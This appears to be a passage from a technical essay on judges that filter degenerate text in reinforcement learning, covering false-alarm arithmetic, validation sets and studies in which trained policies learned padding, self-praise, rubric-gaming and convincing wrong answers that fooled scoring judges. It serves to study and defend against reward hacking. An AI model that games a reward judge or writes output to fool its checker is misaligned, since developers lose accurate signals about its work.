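- The judge never receives the faulty part, because a program has shortened the rollout.

The causes of false alarms are partly different:

- The judge confuses length with quality. GPT-4 marked down summaries of one or two sentences, while Llama tended to rate longer ones as irrelevant. The verbosity judge that Zeng and colleagues studied also penalized length.
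- The judge assesses something other than what the prompt specifies. Some models lowered their fluency or coherence scores because a summary contradicted the article. A degeneration judge with this habit would flag fluent wrong answers, which the scoring judge already penalizes.
- The text is sound but unusual, like the terse reasoning notes that a judge could mistake for gibberish.

Formatting may also cause misses. Four of the five judges in Soumik's study strongly preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose. A judge might therefore miss padding in a list that it would flag in a paragraph, though Soumik did not test this.

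### What a flag is worth when faults are rare

Even an accurate judge can be wrong most of the times it raises a flag. Suppose 1% of rollouts are broken, and a judge catches 95% of them and flags 2% of the sound ones. These rates are assumptions, and they are better than GPT-4's on summaries. Out of 10,000 rollouts, the judge would then give these verdicts:

| | Broken | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
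| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Passed | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags are right, or 32%. In general, if b is the share of rollouts that are broken, c the share of those that the judge catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

If a judge caught every broken rollout, the share of flagged rollouts that are actually broken would rise to only 34%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 83%. When faults are rare, developers gain much more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few faults.

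The share of the judge's flags that are correct also depends on which rollouts reach it. If a program first removes four-fifths of the broken rollouts, only 9% of the flags are correct, because the judge still wrongly flags just as many sound ones. If the developer instead chooses prompts that provoke the fault in 30% of rollouts, 95% of the flags are correct, provided the false-alarm rate stays at 2%.

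With a penalty of λ, a broken rollout loses 0.95λ on average and a sound one 0.02λ, so training still favours sound text even though two-thirds of the penalties fall on sound rollouts. But the false alarms may be concentrated on one kind of answer. If all 198 fall on the 400 answers that contain a long table, those answers lose about 0.5λ on average, and the policy learns to avoid tables.

False alarms also do more damage on easy problems. A group of eight correct answers normally leaves the policy unchanged. But if the judge wrongly flags one of them and the trainer sets its reward to 0, that answer gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35, so the whole update comes from the judge's mistake. A false-alarm rate of 2% would affect about 15% of such groups.

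Dropping flagged rollouts is gentler than penalizing them. It lowers the share of broken rollouts from 1% to 0.05% and removes 2% of the sound ones. If all the false positives contain tables, the policy trains on about half as many tables, but it isn't penalized for writing them. Losing sound rollouts matters most on hard problems, where a dropped rollout may be the only correct one in its group.

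A second judge could check the 293 flagged rollouts with about 3% more calls. If it had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, 96% of the flags both judges agreed on would be right. But judges tend to find the same texts confusing, and the small gains from panels in the summary study suggest their mistakes overlap. If the second judge repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 48% of the remaining flags would be right.

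### A validation set for a degeneration judge

A developer can measure these rates before training, but a random sample of rollouts is not enough. In the example above, 1,000 rollouts that the judge passed would contain, on average, half a broken one, so they would reveal almost nothing about misses. A useful validation set needs several parts:

| Part | How to collect it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
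| 1,000 ordinary sound rollouts | Random sample from the policy, after people remove the broken ones | False-alarm rate, to within about 0.9 percentage points if it is near 2% |
| 200 planted faults of each kind | Insert a loop, scramble the words, swap in an answer to another question, or paraphrase a paragraph and add it | Catch rate for each fault, to within about 3 points if it is near 95% |
| Natural faults | Search rollouts with loop tests and token probabilities, then have people confirm the faults | Whether the judge also catches faults that the policy produces itself |
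| Sound text that looks broken | Collect tables, code, proofs with similar cases, requested refrains and terse notes | Where false alarms concentrate |

Planted faults are easy to collect in large numbers and come with known labels, but they may be easier to spot than natural ones. The search for natural faults will miss any that neither test detects, so it helps to include some rollouts that people found by reading, especially ones with fluent padding.

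Two people should label each natural rollout without seeing the judge's verdict. They should answer a separate question about each fault and mark the passage that contains it, since the copy-editors agreed far more on passages than on overall verdicts. The labellers also need to know the subject. The crowdworkers' labels for summaries were too poor to serve as a reference, and someone who can't follow a proof won't know whether its tenth case adds anything. The developer should report the judge's results separately for rollouts on which the labellers disagree, because no verdict can match both labels.

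The developer should use one half of the set to improve the prompt and the other half to measure the result. The share of flags that are correct will be much higher on this set than in training, because the set contains many more faults. To estimate that share in training, the developer can put the measured catch and false-alarm rates into the formula above, along with the share of the policy's training rollouts that are broken. If the degeneration judge reads only rollouts that the scoring judge accepted, the catch and false-alarm rates should be measured on such rollouts too.

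## What happens when a policy trains against the filter

A degeneration filter removes the reward for gibberish but doesn't change the scoring judge. If that judge also overrates padded answers, the policy can still gain reward by padding. No published experiment appears to have tracked a policy as it shifted from gibberish to padding while training with both a filter and a scoring judge. Two experiments trained against something like a degeneration filter. One added a style check for an agent, and the other penalized repetition in long texts. The other experiments used only scoring judges or reward models, so applying their results to filters is an inference.

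### How the fault moves from gibberish to padding

Suppose a scoring judge gives gibberish 0.9, padded answers 0.8 and concise answers 0.7, although the concise answers are the best. The table shows the advantages under GRPO.

| Group of eight | Gibberish | Padded | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 gibberish, 2 padded, 4 concise, no filter | +1.41 | +0.28 | −0.85 |
| The same group, with the reward for gibberish cut to 0 | −1.61 | +0.73 | +0.44 |
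| A later group with 4 padded and 4 concise | None | +0.94 | −0.94 |

At first the filter helps concise answers, because their rewards lie above the group's average. Once the gibberish is gone, the answers' rewards differ only because the judge slightly prefers padding. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into a full-sized update against concise answers. Meanwhile the number of flags falls to zero, so the filter seems to have worked.

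The developer could have the filter flag padding too. The judge overrates padding by 0.1, so the penalty has to exceed 0.1 divided by the gap between the filter's catch rate and its false-alarm rate. A filter that catches 95% of padded answers and wrongly flags 2% of concise ones needs a penalty of about 0.11. If it catches only 30% and wrongly flags 5%, the penalty has to exceed 0.4, and each concise answer it flags by mistake takes that heavy loss.

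Padding is also likely to be more common in early rollouts, because a policy probably pads many of its answers before training but may hardly ever write a lone brace.

### Rubrics that reward saying more

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. A scoring judge marked each rubric criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In one medical run the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on about 92% of criteria.

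The panel then compared the trained model with the original. With the rubric in front of them, the panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
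| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Answers grew much longer during training, so the judges' bias toward longer answers can't explain why they preferred the original model when they had no rubric.

The rubrics may explain it. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether a claim is true or whether something unwanted is absent carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added roughly 13 points out of 100 to the reward. The share of truth and absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, but even a fall to zero would have lowered the reward by only about 4 points. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they trained only one model per setting.

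The judges' mistakes also favoured longer answers. Of 53,447 criteria that a training judge credited and the whole panel rejected, 21.1% involved an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. In another 32.9%, the answer met only part of a criterion that asked for several things. A rambling paragraph on the right topic can therefore earn credit for claims it doesn't make.

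A better judge reduced the damage. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in the medical domain, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the run. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Across the four main runs, overall quality also fell less with the better judge, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 on medical questions and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science questions.

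A degeneration judge whose prompt covered both redundancy and irrelevance might have prevented some of the loss of conciseness, but it would not have prevented false claims.

### Texts that explain how good they are

In creative writing, a model can pad its output by adding a justification after the text. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, measured this in models that write mainly in Chinese. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model in two ways. In the first, a reward model gave each text a single score and the trainer used GRPO. In the second, the trainer picked one text in each group at random as the reference, and a judge wrote a critique comparing each text with the reference and scored both. A text earned +1 if it beat the reference and −1 if it didn't.

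| Training | Mean response length | Mean length of redundant explanation | Explanation as a share of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Pairwise judge | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

Explanations account for about three-fifths of the difference in length between the first two models. Jia and colleagues don't give the unit of length, which could be tokens or characters, but calculating the shares doesn't require knowing it.

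In one example, the user asks for a message that uses food metaphors to comfort a friend after a break-up, without mentioning the break-up. A model trained with single scores wrote the message, then analysed its own metaphors and added that the result met the principles of emotionally intelligent communication. The model trained with the pairwise judge wrote only the message. But when asked for a farewell card for a cat, both models added notes on the design of their cards.

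The single-score model in the table also produced some unreadable gibberish. It still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, compared with 8.29 for the model trained with the pairwise judge. A separate reward model that agreed well with human raters scored the single-score model lower, at 2.83 compared with 3.84. The same training run produced both gibberish and padding, and a filter for gibberish would not have caught the self-justifications.

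As with the fine-tuned maths judge, accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to how useful the judge was for training. The single-score reward model predicted human preferences for creative writing correctly 64.7% of the time and the pairwise judge only 57.5%, yet training with the pairwise judge produced the better writing model. The two set-ups used different training algorithms, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the judge.

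### Repetition under a fixed and a changing rubric

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found that repetition could rise or fall depending on how the judge applied its rubric. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to write short stories. In the baseline, a judge gave each story an absolute score under a fixed rubric. In their method, a frozen copy of the original model compared pairs of stories within a group on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 steps they added a criterion and gave it half the weight, and the older criteria shared the other half.

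The original model had an n-gram repetition score of 11.51. Training against the fixed rubric raised it to 13.58, while training against the changing one lowered it to 7.52. Some stories from the fixed-rubric model also contained stray symbols mid-sentence. In the opening of one, a string of punctuation marks appears where the text should presumably give the number of years a reporter has covered small-town oddities.

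The lower score does not rule out padding, because n-gram counts miss paraphrases. But three professional annotators preferred the stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

In another test, Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single fixed criterion, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. An instruction to avoid redundancy is also a fixed criterion, so a policy that trains against it for long enough might drop useful reminders and summaries, though no one seems to have tested this.

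Motwani and colleagues also tried a form of rubric dropout, in which they left out criteria at random so that the rubric kept changing without a planned sequence. The table shows how often each trained model's stories beat the original model's on two benchmarks.

| Rubric | Scoring | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Absolute | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Criteria left out at random | Absolute | 65.7% | 55.4% |
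| Changing | Absolute | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Fixed | Pairwise | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Changing | Pairwise | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Dropout helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other, so it is at best an unreliable remedy here. Its effect on repetition is unknown because the repetition scores cover only the original model and the methods in the first and last rows. Most of the gain on stories came with pairwise comparison, which takes more compute. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so a rubric with 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons per prompt.

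Pairwise comparison wouldn't remove a judge's preference for padding, because a judge that prefers padded stories would still pick them. It does stop the average reward from drifting upwards, since each win for one story is a loss for another, but the reward curve then can't show that all the stories have become worse.

### Adding a check to the reward

The most direct evidence for a degeneration judge comes from a style check that stopped an agent from earning reward by filling its messages with complex template code. The exploit had appeared in search tasks, where only the final message to the user counted, so the reward depended entirely on one judge's verdict. But template code is about as easy to recognise as gibberish, so the check's success is only weak evidence that it would catch fluent padding.

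In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) expected repetition and included a penalty for it in the reward from the start. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of several thousand words, with separate rewards for length, writing quality and format. For a 3,000-word essay, the length reward is 1 if the text has between 2,700 and 3,300 words. Below that range, it is the number of words divided by 2,700.

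On its own, the length reward encourages duplication, because a 1,500-word essay scores 0.56 and the same essay pasted twice scores 1. The format reward therefore penalizes passages that overlap in meaning, as well as checking that the output has the required structure.

The trainer calculates a separate advantage for each reward and averages them:

final advantage = (length advantage + quality advantage + format advantage) / 3.

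This keeps a reward with a large numerical range from dominating the others, but it doesn't guarantee that duplication lowers the final advantage. If repeating the essay raised the length advantage by 1.5, lowered the format advantage by 1, and left the quality score unchanged, the final advantage would still rise by 0.17. To discourage duplication, the repetition penalty has to outweigh the gain from added length.

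Wu and colleagues' finished model scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench and beat six strong models in most pairwise comparisons. The pairwise comparisons, some of them by human readers, are the better evidence, because Jia and colleagues' partly unreadable model scored 8.87 on the same benchmark. The repetition penalty's contribution is unclear because Wu and colleagues' ablations removed the thinking step and the extra pretraining but kept the penalty.

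### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Reward can also push a policy towards answers that are short, readable and wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, using the model itself as the judge, and gave the judge no reference answers. Zhou used pairs of accepted and rejected answers instead of GRPO, and made the policy answer without long reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

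Over two rounds of training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average and looked tidy. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, three of five runs showed the same inflation in acceptance, but the outputs in those runs became longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to 40–44%. A filter for padding might have flagged some outputs in the Gemma runs, but it would have had nothing to flag in the first experiment.

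The remedy in this case was to make the scoring judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the answer. Having the judge solve the problem without seeing the policy's answer worked equally well. On the full test set, the changed judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

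Zhou also took the training reward from the judge that solved problems blind. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the policy had found no way to fool it.

This need not contradict Zhao and colleagues, who suspected that large judges go wrong by solving the question themselves. Zhou's judge has no reference answer to mistakenly compare with its own solution, so it must use the policy's answer.

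The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't wrongly accept answers at a rate higher than its own error rate, which was 7% here. On programming problems, committing to a solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse and an 8-billion-parameter judge better.

Adding more ordinary judges didn't solve the problem. A panel of three models from different families still accepted at least 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers when all three had to agree. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the panel's wrongful acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%. A panel of degeneration judges could fail in the same way if all its members accept the same padding.

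A judge that flags degenerate text has no single correct answer to commit to before it reads a rollout. To detect padding, it could instead list what a good answer needs to contain, then read the rollout and flag any text that matches nothing on the list. Zhou mentions committing to a rubric in advance as future work, but this has not been tested for redundancy.

### Looking for the onset in training logs

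A developer who can't prevent the shift to padding would at least like to notice when it begins. That is hard to study in ordinary runs, because nobody knows exactly which biases the judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a training environment with a bias that they add themselves. One judge scores the answer under a rubric, and a second checks for one chosen feature. The reward is

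reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

Wang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on two datasets with each of four features: specific words, phrases of blessing, a particular output format and explicit self-praise. The self-praise resembles the explanations in *Writing-Zero*. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the feature, and the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell.

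The onset is the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature both pass their thresholds. Because the thresholds are arbitrary, the reported onset is the most common result from 12 pairs of thresholds. The table shows the runs on instruction-following prompts.

| Feature | Odds ratio with good answers | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
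|---|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| Output format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature is in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 32% of poor ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio 0.53. Features that were more common in good answers spread sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the answers. Padding that accompanies thorough answers might therefore spread early. If it mostly accompanies weak answers, it could spread hundreds of steps later, after a developer has stopped looking for it.

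The damage was substantial even though it started late. On an instruction-following benchmark, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 31.7 for the untrained model and 33.3 for the model trained without any added bias.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches a training log for the step at which hacking began. Each log entry contains the step, prompt, output and score. The agent reads samples, runs calculations on them and reports the onset with its evidence. The known onsets in CHERRL can be used to test such an agent, but they are sometimes imprecise. For the format bias, an alarm at step 440 would fall within the range even though it came 139 steps after the reference onset.

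CHERRL is also easier than an ordinary run because each of its runs has a single added bias with a recognisable form, whereas a real scoring judge may slightly reward several kinds of padding. But the agent needs no access to the scoring judge, so a developer could run the agent on any log, including one from a run with a degeneration filter.

### What a training log cannot reveal

A log can reveal a loop, because the fault is in the text. It can't by itself reveal which of the rewarded answers are correct. This follows if the log contains only prompts, outputs and verdicts, the judge's error rates during training are unknown, and whoever reads the log has no other way to check the answers. Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and w the share of wrong ones. The share of all answers that it accepts is then

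p = at + (1 − a)w.

The log records how often the judge accepts an answer, but not how often the policy is right or how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer. If the judge accepts 94% of answers, the policy could be right 94% of the time with a perfect judge, or 20% of the time with a judge that accepts nearly everything.

Measuring the judge's error rates before training seems to solve this, because the equation then gives

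a = (p − w) / (t − w).

In Zhou's experiment, the judge initially accepted 65.1% of wrong answers (w) and 96.4% of correct ones. It accepted 71.6% of all answers (p), and from this the formula correctly estimates the policy's accuracy at 21%. After training, p was 93.8%. With the original acceptance rates, the formula now gives an accuracy of 92%, but the true figure was 20%. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so the old value of w no longer applied.

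A policy that trains against a degeneration judge will tend to produce whatever padding the judge misses, so a catch rate measured before training may be far too high by the end. To update it, the developer needs new labels for outputs from later checkpoints, made by people or by a judge that isn't used in the reward.

The agent in CHERRL can infer more than the log records to the extent that it can judge the answers itself. For example, if it can solve a maths problem, it can detect that a rewarded answer is wrong. Its conclusions then depend on its own ability and biases, which may include the scoring judge's bias toward padded text.

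Mahmoud and colleagues used a different source of information, the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the policy write ten answers to each question, and then measured how probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. If the policy has learned to satisfy the rubric, the answers should be about as probable without it as with it. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. With the weaker judge, it stopped improving midway through training, while the training reward kept rising.

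This measure could tell a developer when to stop a run whose judge is crediting answers that don't meet the rubric. But it only measures progress towards the rubric, so it can miss declines in qualities the rubric leaves out. With the stronger judge on medical questions, the measure kept improving until the final checkpoint, although conciseness had fallen by almost three points by then.
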